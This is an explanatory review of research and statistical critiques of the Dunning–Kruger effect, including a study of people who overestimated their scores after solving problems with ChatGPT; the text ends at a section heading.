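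These results make lying an unlikely explanation, because people who knew their score could have collected $100 by reporting it. But each quartile contained only about ten people, half of whom were offered no reward, so the experiments could easily have missed a modest effect. The finding that rewards made low scorers worse also comes from a handful of people and may be due to chance. Some shooters seemed confused about whether a rank of 1 was the best or the worst, which adds noise to their estimates.

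Payment also cannot separate inability from sincere wishful thinking, because people who have convinced themselves that they did well will bet on it. In *Unskilled and Don't Want to Be Aware of It*, Kim, Chiu and Bregant (2015) had people complete a task about visual puns, then changed how personally relevant the task seemed before asking them to estimate how well they had done. Low scorers overestimated themselves less when the task seemed to have little to do with them. Missing knowledge of puns cannot explain this difference, because the researchers changed the task's apparent relevance only after people had finished it. A wish to feel good about oneself therefore probably contributes to the pattern, even though payment does not remove it.

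### Hard tests and wrong rules

Kruger's earlier finding that people rate themselves below average at hard things raises a problem for the dual-burden account. If everyone thinks they did badly on a hard test, low scorers will be about right and high scorers will be far too modest. Burson, Larrick and Klayman tested this in 2006. According to Ehrlinger and colleagues' description of the study, participants took trivia quizzes and word games in versions that seemed either easy or difficult. Their estimated ranks depended heavily on which version they got and little on how well they did. Low scorers were the most mistaken group after the easy version, and high scorers were the most mistaken after the difficult one.

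Burson and her colleagues concluded that people at every level of skill are about equally bad at judging their rank, and that the choice of test determines which of them appear least accurate. Ehrlinger and colleagues replied that the 1999 tests were far from easy, since students answered only 49 to 66 percent of the questions correctly on average. That reply is only partly convincing, because Burson's argument depends on how hard a test seems, and the card puzzles seemed manageable to students who had failed nearly all of them.

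The argument explains errors in rank better than errors in score. If low scorers think they got 14 questions right when they got 10, they have misjudged their own answers, and a mistaken idea of what classmates found difficult doesn't explain that. The difficulty experiments therefore give good reason to distrust studies that report only percentiles, but less reason to doubt that low performers overestimate their scores.

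People who fail a test can find it easy if they have a wrong rule that gives them a quick answer to every question. Dunning's review of this research, *The Dunning–Kruger Effect*, lists such mistaken beliefs among the reasons that people find it hard to notice their own ignorance. *The Hobgoblin of Consistency* (Williams, Dunning and Kruger, 2013) reports six studies of these beliefs, using logic, intuitive physics and investment problems. People who approached the problems more consistently rated their performance more highly, whether or not their approach was right. Those who followed a wrong rule on every question rated their performance almost as highly as those who always followed the correct one.

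Some low scorers guess and may suspect that they did badly, while others apply a firm rule and feel as sure as an expert does. The second group fits the card-puzzle experiment well and may be responsible for much of the overconfidence on tests with tempting wrong answers.

The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of problems with an intuitive but wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In *Dunning-Kruger effects in reasoning*, Pennycook, Ross and colleagues (2017) found that low scorers on this test overestimated their results. On a questionnaire, they also reported enjoying hard thinking more than their results suggested. People's estimates of their test scores predicted their questionnaire answers as well as their real scores did. Researchers who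 use such a questionnaire to find careful thinkers will therefore also select people who mistakenly believe they are careful.

### Political knowledge

Surveys about politics have often found the Dunning–Kruger pattern. Social Science Space's *Americans knowledge deficit and confidence surplus about politics* (2022) describes a quiz given to 1,209 people, with questions such as which party controlled the House of Representatives. About 70 percent were overconfident, and many who thought they were among the best had some of the lowest scores. PsyPost's *People with the least political knowledge tend to be the most overconfident* reports another study in which the gap between estimated and actual results was widest among the lowest scorers.

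Hall and Smith (2026), in *They Know What They Know and It Ain't Much*, found little sign of the Dunning–Kruger effect. Their data came from 1,985 students in an introductory politics course at the University of Nebraska, over 11 semesters between 2018 and 2023. Dolan (2025) explains in *Study finds little evidence of the Dunning-Kruger effect in political knowledge* that the students took a 42-question test and rated their knowledge of American politics from 0 to 10, where 10 meant that they could run a presidential campaign. They could do the two in either order, and about a third took the test first. Hall and Smith expected these students to rate themselves lower because the test had just shown them how little they knew, but the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly. Students scored about 60 percent on average, and both groups gave themselves modest ratings.

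Hall and Smith suggest that the difference comes from how researchers ask. People who have just taken a test may assume they did better than average on it, but admit they know little about politics in general. The 1999 studies don't support this distinction. Kruger and Dunning asked students to rate both their general ability and their performance on the test, and the ratings of general ability were slightly higher each time (the 66th percentile against the 61st for logic, the 71st against the 68th for grammar). A more likely explanation is that they asked students to compare themselves with classmates, while the 0-to-10 scale involves no such comparison.

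Hall and Smith's measure of overconfidence also has a problem. They divided students into five equal groups by test score and again by self-rating, then subtracted one group number from the other. The average difference was close to zero in all 11 semesters. But if the groups were ranked within the same set of students, the average has to be close to zero, even when the Dunning–Kruger pattern is extreme. For example, if five students, one in each group, rated themselves in exactly the opposite order to their scores, the differences would be 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, which average zero.

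| Group by test score | Group by self-rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 5 | +4 |
| 2 | 4 | +2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 5 (highest) | 1 | −4 |

The average difference between self-ratings and scores can be zero even when the lowest scorer overestimates themselves enormously. Hall and Smith also used standardized scores, which have the same property because both sets of scores then average zero across the whole sample. To test for the pattern, they would have to compare the differences among low scorers with those among high scorers. The data show that students can give themselves low marks for political knowledge, and that taking a test first did not change those marks. But they are weak evidence that the least informed students knew they were the least informed.

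### Solving problems with the help of AI

If low scorers overestimate themselves because they lack the skill to check their answers, the pattern should change when something else supplies the answers. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, published in a journal as *AI Makes You Smarter, But None the Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people use ChatGPT to solve 20 problems from the law school admission test. Participants scored about three points higher than 3,543 people who had earlier taken the same kind of test without AI, but they overestimated their scores by about four points. People with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged their own results less accurately.

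Fernandes and colleagues fitted a computational model to the estimates and concluded that the Dunning–Kruger pattern, which usually appears on this task, had disappeared. A second study with 452 people gave the same result. This conclusion depends on the model, because the simple averages in the first study still showed overestimates falling from 4.5 points in the lowest quartile to 1.7 in the highest. Some decline would be likely in any case, since high scorers have less room to overestimate on a 20-question test. The first study's comparison group, which worked without AI, was also tested at another time, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

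HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a research institute's account of the work, adds that participants could earn extra money for judging their results accurately. Most rarely sent ChatGPT more than one message per question. They often pasted in the problem and accepted the answer, which gave them little chance to notice errors. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) offers an explanation for the flatter pattern. Without tools, both the quality of a person's work and their ability to judge it reflect their skill. With AI, a beginner can hand in the same work as an expert because the system supplies part of the skill.

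If that explanation is right, people who accept an assistant's answers unchecked should all misjudge their scores in much the same way, whatever their own ability at logic. Their error would depend mostly on how well the assistant did. People who expected 17 correct answers out of 20 would overestimate by four points if the assistant got 13 right and underestimate by three if it got all 20 right.

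## How much of the Dunning–Kruger pattern statistics alone produces

People on average rate themselves too high, and their ratings correlate only weakly with their test scores. Even if low scorers have no special difficulty judging themselves, these two facts are enough to produce the Dunning–Kruger pattern, in which low scorers overestimate themselves far more than high scorers do.

### Deriving the pattern

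Suppose that IQ scores average 100 and self-estimated IQs average 115, that both have a standard deviation of 15, and that they correlate at .30, the usual figure for intelligence. The 15-point bias is a round number, slightly larger than the typical better-than-average effect. If both sets of numbers follow a bell curve, the average self-estimate of people with a given IQ is:

average self-estimate = 115 + .30 × (IQ − 100)

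People with an IQ of 80 are 20 points below average, but they rate themselves at 109, only 6 points below the average self-estimate. The table shows the averages for each quarter of the population, first without the 15-point bias and then with it. The gaps are calculated from unrounded figures.

| Quarter by IQ | Average IQ | Self-estimate, no bias | Gap | Self-estimate, 15-point bias | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
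| Bottom | 81 | 94 | +13 | 109 | +28 |
| Second | 95 | 99 | +3 | 114 | +18 |
| Third | 105 | 101 | −3 | 116 | +12 |
| Top | 119 | 106 | −13 | 121 | +2 |

Regression to the mean alone makes the bottom quarter overestimate themselves by 13 points and the top quarter underestimate themselves by 13 points. Adding a bias that raises everyone's estimate by 15 points roughly doubles the error at the bottom and almost cancels it at the top. The result resembles the graphs from the 1999 experiments.

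In this calculation, self-estimates scatter around their average with the same standard deviation, about 14 points, at every IQ, so it does not assume that low scorers are worse judges of themselves.

A weak correlation produces the pattern unless self-estimates vary much more than IQ scores do. For each extra point of IQ, the average self-estimate rises by the correlation times the standard deviation of self-estimates divided by that of IQ, here .30 × 15 ÷ 15 = .30 points. If self-estimates had a standard deviation of 50, the average would rise by a full point, and people at every IQ level would overestimate by 15 points on average. But about one person in ten would then claim an IQ below 50. Real self-estimates vary far less than that, so in practice the pattern nearly always appears.

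The calculation assumes a correlation of .30, which means that people know little about their own intelligence. If the test is right, someone who scores 81 and claims 109 has made a real mistake. But the graph alone can't show that low scorers know less about themselves than high scorers do.

### One test used twice

Test scores never measure skill perfectly, and most studies use the same score both to sort people into low and high performers and to judge their self-estimates. Critics call this double-dipping. A student whose skill is worth 14 out of 20 might expect to score 14 but get unlucky questions and score 11. The bad luck moves the student towards the low scorers and makes an accurate estimate look three points too high. A lucky student with the same skill and estimate might score 17, join the high scorers and seem to have underestimated by three points.

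Feld, Sauermann and De Grip (2017), in *Estimating the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence*, worked out the size of this error. They describe the pattern by its slope, the change in overestimation for each extra point of score. When people make their estimates before the test, and luck is random, the slope comes out as:

measured slope = true slope − (1 + true slope) × (1 − reliability)

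If skill and overconfidence are unrelated, the true slope is 0. With a test reliability of .50, the measured slope is still −.50, so people who score 10 points lower appear to overestimate by 5 points more. Estimates made after the test are less affected, because by then people know about some of their luck, such as whether they revised the right topics, though they still don't know which of their guesses were correct.

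The effect of double-dipping therefore depends on how reliable the test is. In the IQ example, which uses a good test with a reliability of .90, sorting people by true IQ instead of by score changes the gaps for the bottom and top quarters from 28 and 2 points to 27 and 3. Short online tests are less reliable. Cobeta and Greenberg (2024), in *Is the Dunning-Kruger effect real?*, estimated that their IQ measure correlated at .75 with general intelligence, which implies a reliability of about .56. At that reliability, the true gaps would be 22 and 8 points, and about half of the apparent difference between the two quarters would come from luck on the test.

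#### Early attempts to remove the noise

Krueger and Mueller published the first statistical critique in 2002 (Krueger is not the Kruger of the original paper). They argued that regression to the mean and the better-than-average effect together produce the pattern, as in the calculation above. To avoid using the same scores twice, they measured skill with one test and overestimation with another, and the pattern disappeared.

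Feld and colleagues point out that a noisy measure of skill also pulls the slope towards zero, and that Krueger and Mueller's tests were very noisy. When people retook the tests, their two scores correlated at .56 on the easy test and only .17 on the difficult one. A true slope of −.60 would show up as about −.34 with the easy test and −.10 with the difficult one, so the method could easily have missed a real relationship.

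Kruger and Dunning, in a reply in the same journal, and Ehrlinger and colleagues, in 2008, reported that the pattern survived when they corrected for unreliable tests. According to Feld and colleagues, the 2008 correction divided the slope of overestimation by the test's reliability, which makes the error worse. In the example where skill and overconfidence are unrelated and the test's reliability is .50, it would turn a false slope of −.50 into −1.00. Dividing by reliability does correct a different slope, the rise in people's estimates for each point of score, which goes from .50 to its true value of 1. McIntosh and Della Sala (2022), in *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect*, count the 2008 adjustment among those that weakened the pattern, which would fit the valid calculation better.

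#### Using earlier grades

Feld and colleagues needed a measure of skill that was less noisy than a second short test and was unaffected by luck on the first. They asked economics students at Maastricht University to predict their grade, from 0 to 10, four weeks before an exam. Students who predicted within a quarter of a point of their grade entered a draw for €20 vouchers. The 67 students with complete data expected 7.07 on average and got 6.45.

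Feld and colleagues used each student's average first-year grade, usually based on eight courses, as the independent measure. They predicted every student's exam grade from it, then related overestimation to the predicted grade instead of the real one. Luck on the exam day cannot affect a prediction based only on earlier grades, so it no longer affects both sides of the comparison.

The ordinary method gave a slope of −.77. Using earlier grades gave a slope of −.60, so about three quarters of the apparent relationship remained. On the corrected line, a student whose skill corresponded to a 4.5 would overestimate their result by about 1.8 points, and a student at 7.8 would underestimate it by 0.2. Together, the two slopes imply that the exam's reliability was about .58, which is plausible for a single test.

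The correction assumes that luck in the first year was unrelated to skill, to luck in the later exam and to overconfidence. The last assumption is the most doubtful, since a lucky first year might make students overconfident. That would make the corrected slope too shallow, so Feld and colleagues treat −.60 as a lower bound on the strength of the relationship.

*Skill and self-knowledge* reports a similar laboratory result. Skill, measured in a separate block of trials, still correlated at −.43 with errors in estimated score and at −.57 with errors in estimated rank.

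### Random numbers, guessing and the ends of the scale

Other critics simulated data to see whether the pattern would appear without any psychological cause. Ackerman and colleagues did this in 2002, and Edward Nuhfer's team published more simulations in the journal *Numeracy* in 2016 and 2017. The simplest version gives each imaginary person two random percentiles, one as a test score and one as a self-estimate. The bottom quarter averages the 12.5th percentile on the test, but every quarter averages the 50th in self-estimates, so the bottom quarter overestimates by 37.5 points and the top quarter underestimates by the same amount.

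McGill University's *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Is Probably Not Real* (2021) brought these simulations to a wide audience. They show that the quartile graph is a poor test of the dual-burden account, but they don't show that people judge themselves accurately. Simulated people whose estimates are random numbers have no self-knowledge, and the lowest scorers among them badly misjudge themselves. Random estimates also average around the 50th percentile, whereas the average in real groups is usually well above it.

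Ackerman's team found better evidence of self-knowledge in real data. They tested 228 adults and found that self-ratings corresponded to scores and distinguished between a person's different abilities, as Gelman (2021) recounts in *Can the “Dunning-Kruger effect” be explained as a misunderstanding of regression*.

The limits of a scale can also produce part of the pattern. Someone who scores 0 can't underestimate their score, so any error is an overestimate. Cobeta and Greenberg simulated 1,000 people who guessed their own skill with some random error, then raised the lowest possible score and lowered the highest. A small Dunning–Kruger pattern appeared, and it grew when they made the test noisier. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022) base their explanation on the same kind of limits in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*.

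Krajč and Ortmann proposed a related explanation in 2008. Many of the studies took place at selective universities, which admit only the upper tail of the ability range, so most students would be near the low end of that tail, with a few far ahead. Random errors and the limits of the scale could then together produce the pattern. Schlösser and colleagues replied that universities select on many things besides ability, so their students' ability probably follows something close to a bell curve. They calculated that even the bunched distribution would explain only a small part of the pattern.

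#### Sensible guesses

Cobeta and Greenberg also describe how people could produce the pattern by reasoning well. Someone who has never played darts should start by assuming average ability among beginners. Three bad throws should lower that estimate only a little, because average players miss too, but a hundred should lower it a lot. People with little evidence about their skill will therefore rate themselves closer to the average than they are, and the unskilled will overestimate themselves.

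With sensible guessing, unlike with a noisy test, the unskilled players really are worse than they think. Cobeta and Greenberg call this a real effect that needs no irrationality. They couldn't tell how much of the pattern among their own 1,817 participants came from sensible guessing and how much came from noise in the test. Sensible guessing also doesn't explain why most groups place themselves above average, and they suggest that an ordinary better-than-average effect is also present.

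#### People who didn't try

Nuhfer and Fleisher (2026), in *Unskilled but Aware of It*, looked at participants who click through a test without reading it. They took 11,229 real scores on a science literacy test, along with the estimate each person made after finishing, and compared them with 11,229 simulated sets of random answers. At least 90 percent of the real participants seemed to have made an effort. These people judged themselves reasonably well and were as likely to estimate slightly too low as slightly too high. Random guessers could account for nearly all of the gross overestimates.

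Guessing would have this effect on, for example, a test with four options per question. People who answered at random would get about 25 percent right, and if they also picked their self-ratings at random, those would average 50. They would look unskilled and unaware of it, but their responses would not measure their skill or self-awareness. Low-stakes online tests probably attract many participants like this. Still, the comparison shows only that guessers could explain the gross overestimates, because people who tried hard, understood little and felt confident would produce much the same data.

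A colleague of Nuhfer's, writing for Social Science Space, reports that on a 25-question version of the test, 16.5 percent of the bottom quarter significantly overestimated themselves and 3.9 percent significantly underestimated themselves, so nearly 80 percent came fairly close. Dunning (2022), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, objects that Nuhfer's team lost much of the detail by sorting people into crude groups, such as those more or less than 20 points overconfident. Even in the bottom-quarter figures, large overestimates were about four times as common as large underestimates. The limits of the scale would produce some imbalance, since low scorers have more room to overestimate themselves than to underestimate themselves.

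### Testing for unequal errors and a bent line

Regression to the mean and a general bias both leave a straight line with equal scatter around it, as in the IQ example. Low scorers who know themselves unusually badly should change that pattern. Their self-estimates might scatter more widely around the line, or the line might be flatter among low scorers than among high scorers, making it curve. Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, tested for both in 929 people from the general community, who rated their own intelligence and took Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a test of completing visual patterns.

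Researchers in one study tested whether the size of people's errors in rating themselves varied with intelligence. They measured how far each person's self-estimate lay from the line relating self-estimates to measured intelligence, then correlated that distance with measured intelligence. The correlation was −.05, not significantly different from zero, and the line was almost perfectly straight. They concluded that the Dunning–Kruger effect may exist for some skills but is probably much smaller than earlier studies suggested.

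A correlation of −.05 in a sample of 929 has a confidence interval from about −.11 to .01, so a small effect in the expected direction would also fit the data. The test for unequal errors will also miss poor judgment among low scorers if nearly all of them mistakenly believe they are slightly above average, because their estimates will lie close together. The test for curvature has a better chance of detecting this.

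#### Hiller's objection

Participants rated their intelligence by marking one of 25 boxes, and Gignac and Zajenkowski converted the boxes to IQs from 40 to 160 in steps of five. Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, argues that this misrepresents what people meant. Someone who marks box 20 probably means that they are smarter than about 80 percent of people, an IQ of 112. The conversion gave them 135, the 99th percentile.

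| Box marked | IQ assigned by Gignac and Zajenkowski | IQ suggested by Hiller |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 86 |
| 10 | 85 | 95 |
| 13 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 135 | 112 |
| 23 | 150 | 119 |

Someone with an IQ of 84.5 who marked box 10 was almost exactly right by the original scoring but overestimated by about 11 points by Hiller's. Someone with an IQ of 115.5 who marked box 23 overestimated by 34.5 points by the original scoring and by about 3.5 by Hiller's. Hiller therefore suspected that the original conversion had masked overestimates among low scorers and produced false ones among high scorers. In support, he noted that the most intelligent participants in this sample overestimated themselves on average, which is unusual.

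These examples measure the distance between a person's estimate and their true IQ, while both of Gignac and Zajenkowski's tests use distances from the fitted line. Stretching the whole scale evenly does not change the result of either test. Only uneven spacing between boxes can affect them, and Hiller's scoring is noticeably uneven only in the last few boxes at each end. He also acknowledges that he assumed, without checking, that people were thinking in percentiles.

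In their reply, *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect* (2023), Gignac and Zajenkowski rescored their data as Hiller recommended and again found no evidence for the effect. They also found one earlier study that had asked people for percentiles, as Hiller advised for future work. Its data largely failed to support the effect when analysed with their test for curvature.

#### A small effect in another sample

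Dunkel, Nedelec and van der Linden (2023) repeated the analysis on different data and did find a small effect. Their measure of self-rated intelligence combined two questions, one with only six possible answers and the other with only four. They rescaled the totals to average 100 with a standard deviation of 15. Hiller doubts this scoring as well, because nobody knows whether the step from "about average" to "slightly above average" is as large as the next one. The analysis tests whether a line bends, and uneven steps can create or hide a bend.

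A small effect there is consistent with a null result in 929 people. Studies of other abilities have not found a large effect either. *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* reports little evidence of the effect, whether people estimated their own performance or how they compared with others.

### Whether the most able are the most overconfident

Dawson and de Meza (2026), in *Talking the talk, not walking the walk*, argue that the true pattern is the reverse of Dunning–Kruger. They start from an evolutionary theory in which confidence works like a peacock's tail, a display that only a healthy bird can sustain. A novice driver with extreme self-belief will probably crash, while a near-expert with the same self-belief probably won't. Overconfidence therefore harms capable people less, and they gain more when others believe in them. If this is right, self-belief should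 rise faster than ability, and the most able should overestimate themselves the most.

Their evidence comes from reanalysing one of the largest repeats of the 1999 experiments, with several thousand participants. In an article for general readers, *Why overconfidence so often leads to success in life* (2026), they explain that they grouped people by expected score rather than actual score, then extended the method to treat randomness in scores and in predictions equally. People with high expectations did better on the test but were also more overconfident. The University of Bath goes further in its account, describing high-ability people as the most overconfident.

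Gelman notes that the right way to judge predictions is to plot the results against them, which is a good reason to group people by expectation. Sensible guessers like the darts players would pass this test, because those who expected 12 points would average 12, although the same people sorted by score would show the Dunning–Kruger pattern. But sorting by expectation also creates a misleading pattern if people's estimates contain noise. When the data in the IQ example are sorted this way, the quarter with the highest self-estimates look deluded, because they claim 134 and average 106, while the quarter with the lowest look accurate, claiming 96 and averaging 94.

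The result therefore depends on the correction for noise in both measures. In the IQ example, self-estimates rise by .30 points for each point of measured IQ. Dividing .30 by the test's reliability gives the rise for each point of true IQ, and the most able are the most overconfident only if that rise exceeds 1.

| Reliability of the test | Rise in self-estimate per point of true IQ | Who overestimates most |
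|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | .30 | The least able |
| .90 | .33 | The least able |
| .56 | .53 | The least able |
| .30 | 1.00 | Everyone equally |
| .17 | 1.76 | The most able |

Assuming that test scores and self-estimates contain equally large errors amounts to a guess about the test's reliability. Deming regression is a standard method for fitting a line when both measures contain errors. Under the equal-error assumption, it gives a slope of exactly 1 in the IQ example, because scores and self-estimates have the same spread. This slope implies a reliability of .30, far below that of a real IQ test. If self-estimates were slightly more spread out than scores, the same method would imply that the most able people were the most overconfident.

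Equal treatment also assumes that errors in self-estimates are random, like luck on a test. Some may be, as when a person hesitates between 12 and 13. But people's estimates of their own intelligence are fairly stable and relate to traits such as self-esteem, so a person who has wrongly believed for years that they are brilliant hasn't made a random error.

Short quizzes can be very unreliable (Krueger and Mueller's difficult test had a retest correlation of .17), so the reversal might hold for some of them, but it doesn't fit the Maastricht exam. Expected grades there rose by .23 points per point of the real grade, so the able students could be the most overconfident only if the exam's reliability were below .23. An exam that unreliable could correlate at no more than about .48 with any measure whose random errors were independent of its own, and first-year grades correlated with it at .60.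 The sample of 67 students leaves some room for chance, but first-year grades, an independent measure of skill, strongly suggest that the weaker students were more overconfident.

### Whether the misjudgement is real

In March 2022, McIntosh and Della Sala argued in *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, that statistical artefacts mostly account for the pattern. Dunning replied that low performers still misjudge themselves, whatever the cause, and that such critics overlook this. He cites a study of more than 1,100 medical students in which those who got a D+ or lower on an exam had expected a B− on average, while those who got an A had expected a B+.

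McIntosh and Della Sala responded that they had never denied the pattern. They objected to treating it as evidence for the dual-burden account, and complained that Dunning used the name "Dunning–Kruger effect" sometimes for the pattern and sometimes for his explanation of it. They wrote that regression occurs between any two imperfectly correlated measures, even precise ones like height and weight. Very tall people are on average less extreme in weight, but nobody concludes that they have a special problem with weight.

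The comparison with height and weight supports a statistical explanation of the pattern, but it doesn't show that people judge themselves accurately. A tall person of ordinary weight has made no error, because weight isn't an estimate of height. But someone who estimates their own score can be wrong. If their true skill is worth a D+ and they expect a B−, they are mistaken, even if a statistician could have predicted that people in their position would overestimate themselves.

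The part of the pattern that comes from double-dipping, by contrast, does not show that people misjudge their skill. A student who deserved a C, expected a C and got a D through bad luck overestimated their grade but judged their skill correctly. Dunning's reply is too broad if it includes that part. Double-dipping made up about a quarter of the slope in the Maastricht data and could make up much more on noisier tests. Dunning's medical students were also sorted by the exam they had tried to predict, so some of those with a D+ had just had a bad day.

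Dunning also offered evidence that doesn't depend on the quartile graph. In a class of 95 medical students learning cardiopulmonary resuscitation, 36 failed, and only three of them realized it before watching a video of themselves. After the video, 17 did. Most of those who failed were unaware of it at first, but we can't tell whether they were worse judges than their classmates without knowing how many of the 59 who passed feared that they had failed. If nearly everyone expected to pass, those who passed were right only because they had done well.

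He also cited a survey of about 1,300 Americans, in which roughly a third claimed to know as much about the causes of autism as doctors and scientists. This group endorsed many myths about autism and showed the least knowledge. McIntosh and Della Sala consider such findings circular, because a knowledge test that includes the myths measures the same thing twice. They made a similar criticism of a study in which the people worst at recognizing false news were the most willing to share it. Both sides claimed support from a large modelling study by Jansen and colleagues.

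Dunning gave another example of the wrong rules that can make low scorers as confident as experts. Asked how much £100 would be worth after 20 years at 5 percent compound interest, people who think money grows by the same amount each year confidently say £200, when the answer is £265. McIntosh and Della Sala agree that a wrong rule like this could cause genuine overconfidence, and that the least skilled may often be the least able to tell their successes from their failures. But they add that being unable to tell which answers are wrong would not by itself make people overconfident, since they may still know that many are wrong.

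## Whether low performers are worse at judging their own answers

People can fail to spot their mistakes without being overconfident. Someone who guesses their way through a test in a language they don't speak can't tell which guesses are right, but they don't expect a good mark. A single estimate of the total score can't show whether a person fails to spot mistakes, is overconfident, or both, so researchers ask people how sure they are after each answer.

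### Sensitivity and bias

According to Fleming and Lau's *How to measure metacognition* (2014), a simple sign of good metacognition (judging one's own thinking) is that a person is more likely to be right when they are confident. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Metacognitive bias is their general tendency to report high or low confidence. Researchers measure bias by averaging a person's confidence separately for right and wrong answers, then taking the midpoint of the two averages. Averaging all answers together would make people who got more right look more confident for that reason alone.

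Suppose three students each get half of a test right and rate their confidence from 1 to 4.

| | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Difference (sensitivity) | Midpoint (bias) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First student | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Second student | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Third student | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

Two students can be equally unable to tell which of their answers are wrong, even though only one of them thinks they did well. The dual-burden account can explain why low scorers overestimate themselves only if low scorers resemble the student who thinks they did well.

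Sensitivity also depends on knowledge, since a person who guesses every answer has nothing to base their confidence on. Researchers allow for this by calculating metacognitive efficiency. They first measure how well the person's answers distinguish correct options from incorrect ones, which is called d′ (d-prime). Then they work out the d′ that a person with perfect insight would need to produce the same confidence ratings. If the person's actual d′ is 1.5 and the d′ needed with perfect insight is 1.2, efficiency is 1.2 ÷ 1.5, or .80, meaning that the person's confidence reflects 80 percent of what they know. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* reports that all the traditional measures depend strongly on how well people do the task, while ratios like this one depend on it only weakly.

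### A model of how people estimate their scores

The modelling study that both Dunning and his critics cite had no confidence ratings for single answers. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence* (2021), asked people to estimate their total score, their rank and how hard the test was, but analysed only the score estimates. They then worked out what the shape of the relation between real and estimated scores implied about how well people judge each answer. Their model treats a test-taker as a sensible statistician who goes through these steps:

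1. The person starts with a belief about their ability, known as a prior. Optimists start higher, and some people hold the belief more firmly than others.
2. After each question, the person thinks they got it right or wrong. They are mistaken with a probability ε (epsilon). At 0 they always know, and at .5 they might as well toss a coin.
3. The person considers how likely these judgements would be at each level of ability.
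4. They combine this evidence with the prior using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. The researchers convert the result into an expected score.

The third step uses two formulas (leaving out an adjustment for lucky guesses):

chance of answering correctly = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

chance of thinking the answer is correct = (1 − ε) × chance of answering correctly + ε × chance of answering wrongly

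A person whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering it correctly, and a person one unit more able has a 73 percent chance. But if both are wrong about whether they answered correctly 40 percent of the time, the first will think they got 50 percent right and the second about 55 percent. These impressions are such weak evidence of ability that they should hardly change anyone's opinion of themselves.

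#### Ten questions, two people

In a simplified example, two people take a ten-question test, and both expect to get 6 right. One gets 2 right and the other gets 8. Each then estimates their score by averaging their expectation with their impression of how many they got right.

If the weaker person misjudges 40 percent of their answers, they recognize 1.2 of their 2 right answers on average and mistake 3.2 of their 8 wrong answers for right ones. They therefore count 4.4 right answers, and their estimate is 5.2, halfway between 4.4 and 6.

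| Answers misjudged | Estimate by the person who got 2 right | Estimate by the person who got 8 right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| 40% by both | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| 40% by the weaker person, 10% by the stronger | 5.2 | 6.7 |

In every row, the weaker person overestimates by more than the stronger one underestimates, even in the two rows where both are equally good at judging their answers. An optimistic prior is therefore enough to produce the Dunning–Kruger pattern.

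The model's result in the first row is odd, because a person who never misjudges an answer could count the right ones and report 2. In the model, they instead estimate their ability, allowing for the chance that a low score was partly bad luck. Jansen and colleagues use this estimate to predict what people say about their score, which is not quite the same thing as their ability.

If low scorers misjudge more of their answers than high scorers do, the line relating estimated to real scores should curve. Gignac and Zajenkowski tested for this curve. Jansen and colleagues compared two versions of the model, one in which everyone has the same probability ε of misjudging an answer and one in which ε falls steadily as the score rises.

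### Two studies of more than 3,500 people

Quartiles give only four points on a graph, too few to show a slight bend. The team recruited Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and gave them 20 grammar or 20 logic questions, as close as possible to those used in 1999. They excluded people who twice failed a check on the instructions or finished in under five minutes, which should have removed many careless guessers.

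| | Grammar | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 3,515 | 3,543 |
| Average score out of 20 | 10.2 | 9.5 |
| Average estimated score | 12.5 | 10.9 |
| Answers misjudged, same share for everyone | 40% | 45% |
| Answers misjudged, from the lowest possible score to the highest | 45% to 35% | 50% to 35% |
| Typical error in predicting a person's estimate, same share | 3.76 questions | 3.97 questions |
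| Typical error, share falling with score | 3.74 questions | 3.94 questions |

In both studies, the model fitted better when it allowed low scorers to misjudge more of their answers, by a margin that would very rarely arise by chance. In that model's best fit to the logic study, the very lowest scorers judged their answers no more accurately than a coin toss would.

Dunning thinks this result supports the dual-burden account. McIntosh and Della Sala reply that the assumed difference in insight explains only a small part of the pattern, at the extreme ends of the range, and that plots by quartile look identical with or without this assumption. The last two rows of the table support them, since the assumption improves the typical prediction by two or three hundredths of a question.

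That comparison slightly understates the advantage of the better version, because no model based on test scores could predict most of the differences between people's estimates. By calculation from the published figures, the single-share version explains about 8 percent of those differences in grammar and 4 percent in logic, and the version with the bend explains about 9 and 5.5 percent. In logic, the bend increases the explained portion by more than a third, but that portion is still very small.

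A bend this small is easy to miss. The team used simulations based on smaller pilot studies to choose a target of 4,000 people per study. Even at that size, about 15 percent of the simulated grammar studies and 18 percent of the logic ones failed to favour the version in which insight depends on skill. An earlier conference paper by the same team, *Modeling the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, found only weak support for a link between skill and insight. Gignac and Zajenkowski's almost straight line, from only 929 people, doesn't contradict these results.

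Jansen and colleagues show that changing how firmly people hold their prior has almost the same effect on the curve as changing ε, so low scorers may judge each answer badly, or they may notice their mistakes but not lower their opinion of themselves. The second possibility fits the students in the 1999 study who marked classmates' tests and did not lower their own estimates. It might also explain why, in the model, even perfect scorers misjudge 35 percent of their answers, which is hard to believe literally.

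### Confidence measured answer by answer

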